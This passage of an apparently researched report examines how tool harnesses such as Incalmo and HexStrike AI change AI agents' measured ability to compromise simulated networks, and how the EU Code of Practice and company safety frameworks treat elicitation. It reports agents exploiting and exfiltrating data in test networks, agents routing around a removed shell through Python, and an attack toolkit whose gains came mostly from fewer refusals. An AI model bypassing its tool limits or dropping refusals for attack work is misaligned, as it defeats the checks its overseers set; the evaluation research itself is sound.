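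Counting the best of five attempts makes the attacks look more dependable than they were. Only Haiku 3.5 fully succeeded on a network in all five attempts, and it did so only on the pipeline simulation. But the measure suits an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds 40% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and the most expensive attack cost about $15 in model fees. On a monitored network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders.

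The model's own ability still mattered with Incalmo. Every model failed on one company-style network, where it had to run a second scan from inside and was distracted by other targets. On networks they only partly compromised, the models often stopped after reaching one goal, although they could have used Incalmo's map to find other routes.

### Which parts of the toolkit mattered

Singer and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of Incalmo to see which ones were responsible, a method called ablation. These results come from the nine-model revision.

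In one ablation, the models had 19 narrow actions, such as reading a file or using one particular exploit, instead of the five broad ones. The models could still query the database and the map. None of the nine models reached a single goal on any of the ten networks. Sonnet 3.7 Thinking did worse than it had with an ordinary shell.

This version of Incalmo resembled a set of thin wrappers with good memory, so its failure is some of the best available evidence that thin wrappers add little to a shell. The comparison is imperfect because the models could use only the 19 actions, whereas a tool server would normally add to a shell rather than replace it.

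The result is also hard to reconcile with the review by Happe and Cito, in which tools with clearly defined inputs recovered much of the performance that smaller models had lost. The length of the attacks may explain the difference. A model that gets 95% of its steps right and can't recover from a mistake will complete a series of 50 steps only about 8% of the time. Clearly defined inputs might raise the 95% a little, but a thick wrapper greatly reduces the number of steps the model has to get right.

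In another ablation, the models kept the five broad actions, which were essential, but could not query the database or the map. They still succeeded on some networks, though on one to five fewer than with the complete toolkit. GPT-4o mini, for example, fully compromised two networks with the database and map and none without them.

The benefit could have come from the expertise in the code or simply from splitting the job into planning and execution. To test this, Singer and colleagues replaced the code behind the broad actions with more copies of Sonnet 3.5 on three of the networks. One copy planned the attack and others tried to carry out each action, with up to ten exchanges apiece. They reached no goals on any of the three. When only one component was replaced at a time, the attacks sometimes partly succeeded. Sonnet 3.5 could therefore do some of the technical work, but not enough steps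 in a row. A higher limit on exchanges might have helped.

The later revision gives more detail on where models with a shell went wrong. Singer and colleagues read the logs from the two networks where those models had done best. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant to any workable attack. Among the relevant tasks, the models got between 6% and 41% wrong. Incalmo reduces both problems because its short menu of actions leaves less room for irrelevant work and its code generates the commands.

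That revision also includes a result for CAI, a public framework that gives models a library of low-level MCP tools. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 used CAI to find the network's web servers but tried three unrelated exploits and gave up. Singer and colleagues conclude that a bigger library of such tools does not solve the problem on networks with many machines.

None of the ablations replaced the model with fixed rules, so, as with PentestChain, some of the success may be due to the toolkit alone. Incalmo's map can suggest the next step, and a simple script that followed its suggestions might have compromised some of the networks. Singer and colleagues tested Caldera, an older attack tool that uses no language model, and it often attacked its own machine. But Caldera lacks Incalmo's map and specialised code, so testing it is a poor substitute for testing such a script.

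### Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a shell

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Singer and colleagues' networks for its September 2025 system card but left out Incalmo, saying that Anthropic's models had improved. The model had a shell on a Kali Linux machine.

Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax simulation in two of five trials, whereas Sonnet 3.5, released a little over a year earlier, failed in all five without the toolkit. But with only a shell, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested.

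Anthropic also published a comparison of three configurations on the Equifax simulation:

| Configuration | Outcome | Source of the technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 with a shell | Failed in 5 of 5 trials; in the published run, it gave up before finding the target machines | The model |
| Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo | Took data from all 48 databases in the published run | The toolkit |
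| Sonnet 4.5 with a shell | Succeeded in 2 of 5 trials | The model |

The two runs with Sonnet 3.5 isolate the toolkit's effect, because they used the same model and network. Adding Incalmo took the model from complete failure to complete success. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. However, the model failed with the shell partly because it gave up. It searched its own machine, decided that the environment was too restricted and stopped. A better prompt might have got it further, though probably not as far as the databases.

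The two runs with a shell differ mainly in the model, though small changes to the prompt or the limits could also have affected the scores, since the published Sonnet 3.5 run dates from November 2024, almost a year before Sonnet 4.5 came out. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the weakness immediately and wrote a working exploit from memory, so on this network its own knowledge substituted for Incalmo's library of exploits.

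Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo and Sonnet 4.5 with a shell differ in both model and tools. Comparing them shows that a stronger model can sometimes manage without a toolkit that a weaker one needed, but not that the two configurations are equally good. Anthropic's accounts differ on how much data Sonnet 4.5 took. According to the 2026 post, it took all the simulated personal data, but the comparison lists "2+" database files, a figure that may cover only an excerpt of the run. The system card counted a trial as a success if the model obtained at least one critical asset, so one or both of the two successes in five trials may have been partial.

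The comparison does not include Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, which would show what the toolkit adds to a stronger model. There is good reason to think it would help. With Incalmo, the older models at least partly compromised nine of the ten original networks. If Anthropic's nine networks came from those ten, older models with the toolkit had already had some success on at least four of the five where Sonnet 4.5 failed.

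The system card treats the failures on those five networks as a "critical gap" that significantly reduces the risk of catastrophic harm. But the failures are evidence only of a gap in what the model can do with a shell, and an inability claim needs broader evidence. Anthropic also concluded that specialised harnesses become less necessary as models improve, and that the improvement can be rapid.

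Later tests partly support this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But harnesses still made a large difference in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a ranking of 18 models by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th by itself but rivalled the leading model with an attack harness, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

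### Tailored tools, absent defenders and few trials

Anthropic acknowledges that Singer and colleagues built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that Incalmo would need new tools to threaten real networks. If a machine has a weakness that Incalmo has no exploit for, the attempt fails. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the same toolkit against an unfamiliar company.

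The tailoring is less of a problem for the finding that a model's score depends heavily on its tools, because the models with a shell faced the same networks and had the programs they needed. The tailoring is also somewhat realistic. The attacker in the AWS case replaced a public toolkit with a custom server within eight weeks, and an attacker who has chosen a victim can adapt tools to that victim's software.

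The networks were also undefended, with no person or program watching for intruders or cutting off machines that behaved strangely. The successful attacks would probably have been harder in a well-run company. The lack of defence makes the failures more convincing, since a model that can't get into an undefended network is unlikely to get into a similar one with defenders. Researchers have started to add defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), for example, placed up to 30 AI defenders on networks from the same benchmark, after AI attackers had completed full attacks there with no defence.

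The networks were also simpler than real ones. They contained only known weaknesses, and the original ten had no Windows machines, which are common in offices. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, describes such benchmarks as too small and too static to support conclusions about large company networks.

Familiarity with the Equifax weakness could also have helped the models, as it may have in Ezetta and Feng's tests, which used the same one. Singer and colleagues doubted that the early models had memorised solutions, given how badly they did with a shell, but warned that later models could be trained on the benchmark once it was published. Sonnet 4.5 clearly recalled the weakness, and might have done much worse on an equally simple one that few people had written about.

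Five trials per model are too few to show reliably that one model is better. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of its five and the other model in none, but if the models were equally good and two of the ten trials happened to succeed, both successes would fall to Sonnet 4.5 about 22% of the time. Other evidence makes luck a less likely explanation. Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded on a pair of 30-machine networks where no earlier Claude model had, and in its published run it solved problems that Sonnet 3.5 never reached.

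The small number of trials also limits what the failures show. A model with a 20% chance of success on a network would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so one network with no successes proves little. Five such networks are much stronger evidence, because if Sonnet 4.5 had a 20% chance on each, it would fail all 25 trials less than 1% of the time. It might still have had a fair chance on one or two of them.

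The evidence for the toolkit's effect is stronger than the evidence for a difference between the two Claude models, because the effect appeared across several models and most of the networks. The size of the effect is less certain, since it was measured on only one benchmark, by the researchers who built the toolkit.

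## Benchmarks that compare agents with and without tool servers

Incalmo is a purpose-built attack toolkit, so its success is weak evidence about the servers people download. Researchers have compared agents with and without ordinary tool servers many times, but mostly on harmless work such as office tasks, online shopping and exam questions. Servers raised scores in some experiments, lowered them in others and made no clear difference in several more. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the agent could use without the server.

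### Tools compared with a mouse and keyboard

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and one larger agent system on 361 everyday computer tasks, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. Without tools, an agent looked at the screen and could only use the mouse and keyboard. With tools, it could also do some jobs in a single call. For example, installing a code editor extension took one call instead of at least four actions.

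The researchers began with 264 tools, 192 from existing MCP servers and 72 produced with OpenAI's o3. Reviewers then removed duplicates and tools that suited only one task, which left 158 tools for seven applications. They judged that the tools could speed up 250 of the 361 tasks. A filter showed the agent only the tools relevant to the application it was using.

This table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

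| Model or system | 15 steps, no tools | 15 steps, tools | 50 steps, no tools | 50 steps, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4 | 31.3 | 33.8 | 39.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 35.3 | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Agent-S2.5 | 36.7 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 49.5 |

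Every model completed more tasks with the tools, although Qwen2.5-VL gained less than a point at the higher step limit and took more steps on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which had the lowest scores without tools, gained the most.

The tools may have helped these two models mainly by sparing them from clicking. Agent-S2.5 combines o3 with a second model that locates items on the screen. Within 50 steps and without tools, it completed 47.1% of the tasks, compared with 12.8% for o3 in the standard harness. Agent-S2.5 raised o3's score far more than the tools did.

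An agent with only a mouse and keyboard is also the wrong baseline for most dangerous-capability tests, because the agent in those tests usually has a shell and can already do many jobs with one command. The tools may also fit the benchmark unusually well, because o3 made its 72 tools from programs that had solved the benchmark's own tasks. The reviewers removed the narrowest tools, but public servers would probably fit a new set of tasks less closely.

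Jia and colleagues then removed the filter, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could choose from all 158 tools at once. On the 250 tasks where tools could help, its accuracy within 15 steps fell from 24.9% to 18.0%. Across all tasks, it fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, which was still about twice the 7.4% it scored without tools.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because small details of the prompt, or chance, can evidently move these scores by several points. When the researchers kept the filter and only shuffled the order of the tool descriptions, the overall score rose to 22.7%. On the 111 tasks where tools should not have helped, the score rose from 9.9% to 18.0%.

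### How extra tools can lower a score

The descriptions in a long tool list take up space in the model's input. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, using one small job in an online code repository. Four of the agent programs they tested sent the model all 44 of a server's tool descriptions with every request, and a typical successful run used about 217,000 input tokens. A fifth program sent only seven descriptions, fetched others when the model asked for them, and used about 71,000. The programs differed in other ways, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference.

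A long list also makes the right tool harder to find. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 servers. Each model normally received the tools it needed plus a fixed set of distractors, and even the best solved 51% of the tasks. When models had to find the necessary tools in a catalogue of 1,168, accuracy fell by another 16 to 23 points. *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, the review of automated penetration testing, found the same problem in security work when it compared versions of one attack framework with 115 and 30 tools. With 115, the model systematically neglected tools relevant to the task.

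Confusion between similar tools now seems to be a smaller problem. In the tests by Kamiński and colleagues, tasks built around similar tools were among the easiest, with an average success rate of about 40%, and models called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs. Combining many tools was much harder. Average accuracy fell from 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools to 13% on those that needed five or more. That fits the experiments with Incalmo, which helped most by reducing the number of steps a model had to get right.

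Even with the right tool, an agent can miss some of the information the tool returns. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes agents that failed cybersecurity challenges after confusing file paths or calling tools by the wrong names. Another suspected cause in the paper is truncated output, where the harness cuts off a long result before the model can read all of it. If the missing part contains the clue, the model may look less capable than it is.

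Tools can also return too much irrelevant text. In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave six models 30 sets of tools, mostly for looking things up, and tested them on comprehension, exam and programming questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.5% overall and 17% on programming, while the amount of input grew between 3 and 237 times. The researchers suggest that the retrieved text interfered with the models' own reasoning.

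However, the researchers had instructed the models to use tools on these questions, and they analysed only the attempts where a model did. The experiment therefore measures the effect of looking something up, whether or not doing so is useful. An agent that can ignore an unhelpful tool should lose less. The average also hides some large gains. For example, GPT-4's score on one set of mathematics problems rose from 39% to 65%.

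### Servers compared with a shell or written code

A model can avoid much of this clutter by writing a program that calls the tools. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with ordinary MCP use, in which every result enters the model's input. When using the program design, the model first loads only the tool definitions it needs, then writes one program for the whole job. The program runs in a separate environment and returns the final result. If it fails, the model reads the error and tries again.

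If an agent has to find the average price in a spreadsheet with a million rows, a program can read the rows and return one number, so the model never has to read the spreadsheet. In tests with ten servers and several GPT models, this design substantially reduced the text the models processed and the time they took. It may work less well for an investigation, because a model that sees only the final result can miss an unexpected clue along the way.

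A shell gives the model similar freedom, and on office tasks it has often beaten tool servers by a wide margin. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, set agents 729 tasks on three business platforms. Some agents had only popular public MCP servers, and others had only a shell. A third group had a single tool that could send any request to the platform:

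| Model | Public MCP servers | Shell | One general request tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 78.7% | 79.2% |

About half of the gap between the servers and the shell came from missing functions. On one platform, the server had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 tasks. When Bechard and colleagues counted only the tasks that every kind of agent could in principle do, Opus 4.6 scored 60.0% with the servers and 78.8% with the shell. Many tools accepted only a few of the details that the platform accepts. The general request tool removed nearly the whole gap without a shell, so the gap came from the narrow tools rather than the protocol. Kali's own server, which accepts any command, should avoid this problem.

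These agents had either a server or a shell, but an attacker can have both. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) makes the more relevant comparison, testing Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of office tasks with a shell, with fixed-input tools, and with both. The shell alone beat the tools alone by 5 to 25 percentage points, and adding the tools to the shell produced no detectable overall gain. This supports the view that testers who grant shell access have covered most thin wrappers.

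*Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) describes one exception, an agent that fixed software projects that would not compile. All its special tools were wrappers around shell commands, yet it did best with the most specific one. With a plain shell, it sometimes followed misleading logs or undid a correct fix. A narrow tool can apparently keep a model focused even when it adds no new ability.

The format in which tools are offered can also affect an agent's score. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) gave six models the same actions, either as MCP tools or as typed commands. In a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with MCP and 56.7% with commands, but in a simulated shop it did slightly better with MCP. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's scores never differed by more than four points between formats, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did about ten points better with MCP in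 the household. An evaluator therefore can't assume that either format will always bring out a model's best performance.

### Comparisons on security tasks

Removing a server had a much larger effect in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026). An agent searching for weaknesses in compiled parts of Windows made 67% fewer discoveries without the server that operated Ghidra, a reverse-engineering suite. But removing the server also removed Ghidra's analysis, so the experiment shows the value of Ghidra rather than of MCP. An agent that ran Ghidra from a shell might have kept much of the benefit.

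The choice of suite also mattered. The agent found an average of 70 distinct bugs per run with Ghidra, 85 with IDA Pro and 87 with Binary Ninja. One likely reason is that Ghidra's output names data fields less often. In functions that all three suites could fully process, Ghidra named the relevant field in only 2% of one common kind of memory access, compared with 14% for IDA Pro and 9% for Binary Ninja. IDA Pro and Binary Ninja are commercial products, so a test that uses only free software could underestimate what a well-funded attacker can do.

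*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) removed the server but kept the analysis, putting a program's entire readable code into the model's input so that the agent did not have to request it piece by piece. This often helped, presumably because the agent had less searching to do. However, only 15 of 90 individual comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, and Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 Pro did worse on one challenge without the server. The method also works only for programs small enough to fit in the input.

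For agents that use a shell, manuals may provide some of the same help as a server's tool descriptions. *KaliBench* (2026) tests whether models can write correct commands for the security programs on Kali Linux. When models had fewer programs to choose from, they mostly stopped picking the wrong one, but they still made mistakes with the exact options. Giving them the documentation helped most. Testers can easily give agents documentation too, although the benchmark covers single commands and not whole attacks.

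Tools with built-in expertise made little difference to GPT-5.5 in *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate attacks for a defender. Some of the benchmark's tools, such as one that picks out suspicious processes, contain detection logic, which makes them fairly thick wrappers. One version of the agent found 91% of the evidence with these tools and 88% without them. It found 84% with only database queries and a source of information about known threats. The model already did well without the specialist tools, so they had little room to help.

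HexStrike AI appeared to help much more in *Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Adding the toolkit to a coding agent that used Claude Sonnet 4 raised its success rate on 26 multi-stage attack tasks by 54 percentage points. But the share of tasks on which the agent took any action rose by 81 points, so without HexStrike it acted on at most five of the 26. Most of the measured gain may come from the agent refusing less often rather than being better able to attack.

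None of these security experiments gave a model the same programs through both a shell and a server, so they don't show how much the server itself contributes. They do show that analysis software and documentation can matter a great deal.

### How far the office results carry over

The findings about missing functions, long tool lists and truncated output should apply to almost any test, because these problems can hinder an agent whether it is filing an invoice or looking for a weakness in a network.

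The size of the gains is less likely to carry over. Most of Bechard and colleagues' tasks take only a few requests to one system, while an attack on one of the networks in the Incalmo experiments involved more than a hundred stages. Models also contain a lot of information about ordinary business software. When Bechard and colleagues let shell agents keep notes from earlier tasks, success rose by 1.6 points on GitLab, a widely used platform, and by 5.3 points on the less common ERPNext. Specialist security and scientific programs may be more like ERPNext, in which case a server with instructions for using them could help more than it did on the office tasks.

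Some of this evidence is out of date because it comes from older models. The average loss in *Help or Hurdle?* comes from models such as GPT-4 and Qwen-2.5, so it is a poor guide to current agents. The scores in *OSWorld-MCP* are also out of date, as is the size of the gains for models that struggled with a mouse. Large catalogues have remained a problem for longer, and Kamiński and colleagues still found it in 2026. The results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are more relevant to strong models, but they cover only office work.

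### What to measure before judging a server

To measure what a server adds, an evaluator needs to compare runs with and without it, keeping the shell, programs, documentation and budget the same. If the server offers many tools, a small selection of them is also worth testing, since an attacker might narrow the list too.

Evaluators should next check whether the server worked. In one configuration that Alier Forment and colleagues tested, a mistake in a settings file gave the server the name of a password instead of the password itself. The repository rejected every request, but the record contained no error and looked like an ordinary partial failure. Once the mistake was fixed, the agent completed the job in all three repeat runs. Running a simple task that any working server should pass would catch such faults before a test. Evaluators should also check that the server is not malicious.

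Agents do not always use the tools that researchers assign to them. Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents often ignored the intended interface. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, agents that had lost their shell tool ran shell commands from inside Python programs. Some also kept trying to call tools that were no longer there, probably because the instructions still mentioned them. Evaluators need the record of tool calls to know what they actually compared.

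The measured benefit of a tool can depend on how many steps or tokens the agent is allowed, so a comparison at one budget could miss a benefit or exaggerate it. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Claude 4 Sonnet gained 5.1 points from tools when it had 15 steps, but only 3.2 points when it had 50. In the Windows experiment, the commercial suites had no advantage over Ghidra after the agent had written one million tokens, and did better only later.

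Evaluators should count refusals separately from failed attempts, and report the best of several attempts, as in the Incalmo experiments. Kamiński and colleagues counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. That rule is better suited to choosing an office assistant for a company than to testing what an attacker could do.

Finally, a result of "no difference" is reliable only if the test included enough runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 independent runs with a server and 40 of 100 without it, and the threshold for concern is 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the server's effect extends about 14 points in either direction, so the server might still raise the model's true success rate past the threshold. With 400 runs in each condition and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 7 points either way, enough to rule out a 10-point gain.

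## What rules and company frameworks say about tools in tests

In the EU, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced AI models to run tests that match what attackers can get out of a model and how people are likely to use it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also describe elicitation in their safety frameworks, though more briefly. None of these texts lists the tools a test must include, so the choice depends largely on how a developer interprets a few general phrases.

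### Who has to follow the EU Code

The Code helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others have to show it in some other way. The safety chapter applies only to the few most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk".

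The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The underlying legal duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, such as demanding access to a model or recalling it, were due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). So a signatory that tested its model in a poor harness faced little immediate risk of a penalty during the first year.

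### What the elicitation appendix requires

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least "state-of-the-art" and that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or of the model deceiving its testers. The appendix gives examples of what to adjust, such as scaffolding, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and the amount of computation the model can use. Signatories need not treat these examples as a minimum, because the Code introduces them with "such as" and its glossary reserves "including" for minimum lists.

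The appendix then sets two minimum duties. Signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. Expected use covers integrations that are planned or under consideration for the model, as well as those already in use with similar models if the signatory knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

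The duty to match attackers depends on the scenario, and signatories write the scenarios themselves. However, every signatory must consider cyberattacks, and the Code's description of that risk includes making it much easier for new attackers to get started, so a signatory that considered only elite hackers would struggle to justify that choice. Still, the Code does not specify what skills, money or software a misuse actor has.

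The Code requires signatories to protect their models from theft by groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It gives no similar profile of people who might misuse a model, so two signatories could follow the same appendix and test against very different attackers.

The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods developers generally accept. A signatory therefore can't defend a plain harness just by showing that its competitors use one too. It may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk, which might be possible for a very weak model but not for one that narrowly fails.

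Under the Code, testing teams also need enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that make a model look less capable. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which should leave time to repair a broken tool server but probably not to try every server that might be relevant.

### The Code applied to HexStrike AI

The attack toolkit HexStrike AI appeared on GitHub the same day the Commission published the Code. Whether a signatory has to include it in a cyber test depends on several phrases in the Code.

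Suppose the signatory's scenario involves a small criminal group with modest technical skills. Such attackers already use HexStrike, and Assured reported that the firewall attacker did. Because the duty to match attackers uses the words "at least" and "match", the signatory must get at least as much out of its model as this group could.

These rules do not require the signatory to install HexStrike itself. It could use a different harness if that harness drew out at least as much performance from the model. For a strong model, a shell with the same programs might be enough, but the signatory would need evidence that its harness was at least as good.

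The duty to match expected use is harder to apply. A developer is unlikely to have planned an integration with HexStrike, so the duty would apply only if people already use the toolkit with similar models and the developer knows this. Google could hardly deny knowing, since its own threat researchers have written about it. However, the Code counts models as similar only if their capabilities are materially similar, so a developer with a much stronger model could argue that nobody has yet used HexStrike with a similar one.

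That argument would exempt the models that most need testing. It should probably fail, because the Code tells signatories to interpret its duties in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

The condition that a signatory "cannot exclude" a similar use leaves more room for disagreement. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot exclude such use. One that offers the model only through its own service might try to detect and block HexStrike, then argue that it need not include the toolkit in its tests. If the block works, this could be a reasonable safety argument, but it relies on a safeguard, so it is no longer an inability claim. The developer would need to test the safeguard against people trying to get around it.

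The requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation does not make HexStrike compulsory either, since its success rates were published without an explanation of how they were measured. The Incalmo experiments are a better reason to include some kind of thick wrapper. A signatory that used only a shell in a similar test would have to explain why those results did not apply to its model.

### Tools published after a model's release

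If HexStrike's planned version 7.0 came out a month after a signatory released a model, the original test might no longer represent what attackers could do.

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most advanced models, a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined". Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or opportunities through "access to additional tools", and any development that makes earlier tests a poor guide to real-world conditions.

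The word "materially" is hard to apply, because the signatory may not know whether a new tool makes a material difference until it reruns the test.

A signatory that adds a security tool to its own model must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. If someone else publishes a tool on GitHub, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the assessment after it becomes aware of the problem, and attackers could be using the tool throughout that period.

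Signatories also have to monitor their models after release. One suggested but optional method is to search software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. With some exceptions, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators could try new toolkits that the developer missed.

A signatory must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless it is about to release a stronger model or another exception applies. One exception covers models whose capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" have not changed. The Code lists access to tools among the affordances and other sources of risk, so the growth in public tool servers arguably makes this exception hard to use.

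Some of this work can happen before release. The report must include the foreseeable conditions in which the signatory's reasoning would no longer hold, and the signatory must allow a safety margin for later improvements and for weak elicitation. The Code does not specify the size of the margin. A developer could make its report much more useful by committing to a numerical threshold for retesting, such as any public toolkit raising a comparable model's score by more than 10 points.

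### What the company frameworks add

Company frameworks matter here because a low test score can end the assessment. Two of them rely on forms of inability claim. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of its capability thresholds as an acceptable risk, because the model should not have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company's safety advisory group to recommend no further action if automated test results stay below preset levels.

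The table compares these two frameworks with the Code:

| Text | How it refers to tools | Whose resources a test should match | Tools that appear later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, July 2025 | Examples of what to adjust in a test | Relevant attackers and expected users | Update the report if new tools materially undermine it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Best presently-available scaffolds"; some thresholds also mention tools | The high end of what attackers in the threat model could do | Monitor elicitation techniques and reassess as needed |
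| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Scaffolding and "other augmentations" | Systems that people will probably build with the model | Test more often if progress makes the safety buffer inadequate |

OpenAI sets a high standard with the word "best", although "presently" limits it to what exists at the time of the test. It also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in the real world. This is sensible, but a claim that a model is unable to do something needs an upper bound. To get one, OpenAI would have to estimate how much better a harness could become. OpenAI says in the framework that it takes this uncertainty into account but does not explain how.

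For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A scientific tool server from 2026 is not part of that baseline, so any help it gives through the model counts towards the threshold. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising each time someone publishes a better tool. However, as with PentestChain, the result combines the model's contribution with the tool's.

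OpenAI's second document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, summarises how the company meets its obligations under the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. Its examples of reasons to update a Model Report include further training, serious incidents and riskier integrations into OpenAI's own systems, but omit the Code's example of additional tools. The list is not exhaustive, and OpenAI still has to follow the Code, but someone who relied on the summary could easily overlook tools that outsiders publish.

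Google DeepMind looks further ahead by trying to assess the systems people will probably build with a model, not just those that already exist. It also acknowledges that others may put far more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, so its evaluations need to be conservative. Both commitments leave the company a lot of discretion, because it only "seeks" to apply "appropriate" scaffolding and decides for itself what is appropriate.

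For a model already in use, Google DeepMind runs a new full assessment mainly when there is a substantially more capable version. A new public toolkit would not meet that condition, though the company might notice the toolkit through its monitoring after release and decide to run more tests. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April update an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

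Anthropic takes a different approach in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version in less than five months. The company says it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is developing too quickly. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety instead. Developers can account for a new toolkit in such an argument without rewriting the policy. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is, and it would prefer third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate.

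One of the policy's biological and chemical thresholds concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another concerns well-resourced teams with millions of dollars. Ready-made servers could matter for both. A novice might need a toolkit that is easy to install, while a team with that much money could adapt one or pay for specialist software.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers regularly update their threat models to reflect how attackers are using AI tools in practice. This is industry guidance, not law. But OpenAI tries to match the attackers in its threat model, so once that threat model includes people with HexStrike, a harness weaker than HexStrike no longer meets OpenAI's own standard.

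### Who gets to see the harness

A Model Report under the Code must describe how the signatory ran its evaluations, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and what access and resources its testers had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code does not explicitly require signatories to list every tool, but a signatory could hardly explain its elicitation without naming the main ones. If the samples are full records of an agent's work, they would also show which tools the model used.

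Signatories send this information to the AI Office. They publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, and signatories can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a complete description of a successful attack harness could help attackers. But an outsider may have no way to find out whether, for example, a model was tested with a reverse-engineering suite.

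OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its capability evaluations for major releases, with redactions where necessary, but its framework does not specifically require it to describe the harness. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports online, also with redactions, and aims to have independent outsiders review them. Reviewers with access to the unredacted reports could check details withheld from the public.

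Other organisations often have only published accounts by which to judge a developer's tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Such comparisons can reward good reporting but can't reliably identify the best tests, because a developer whose report doesn't mention a tool may have left it out of the test or only out of the report.

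### OpenAI's changes in late 2026

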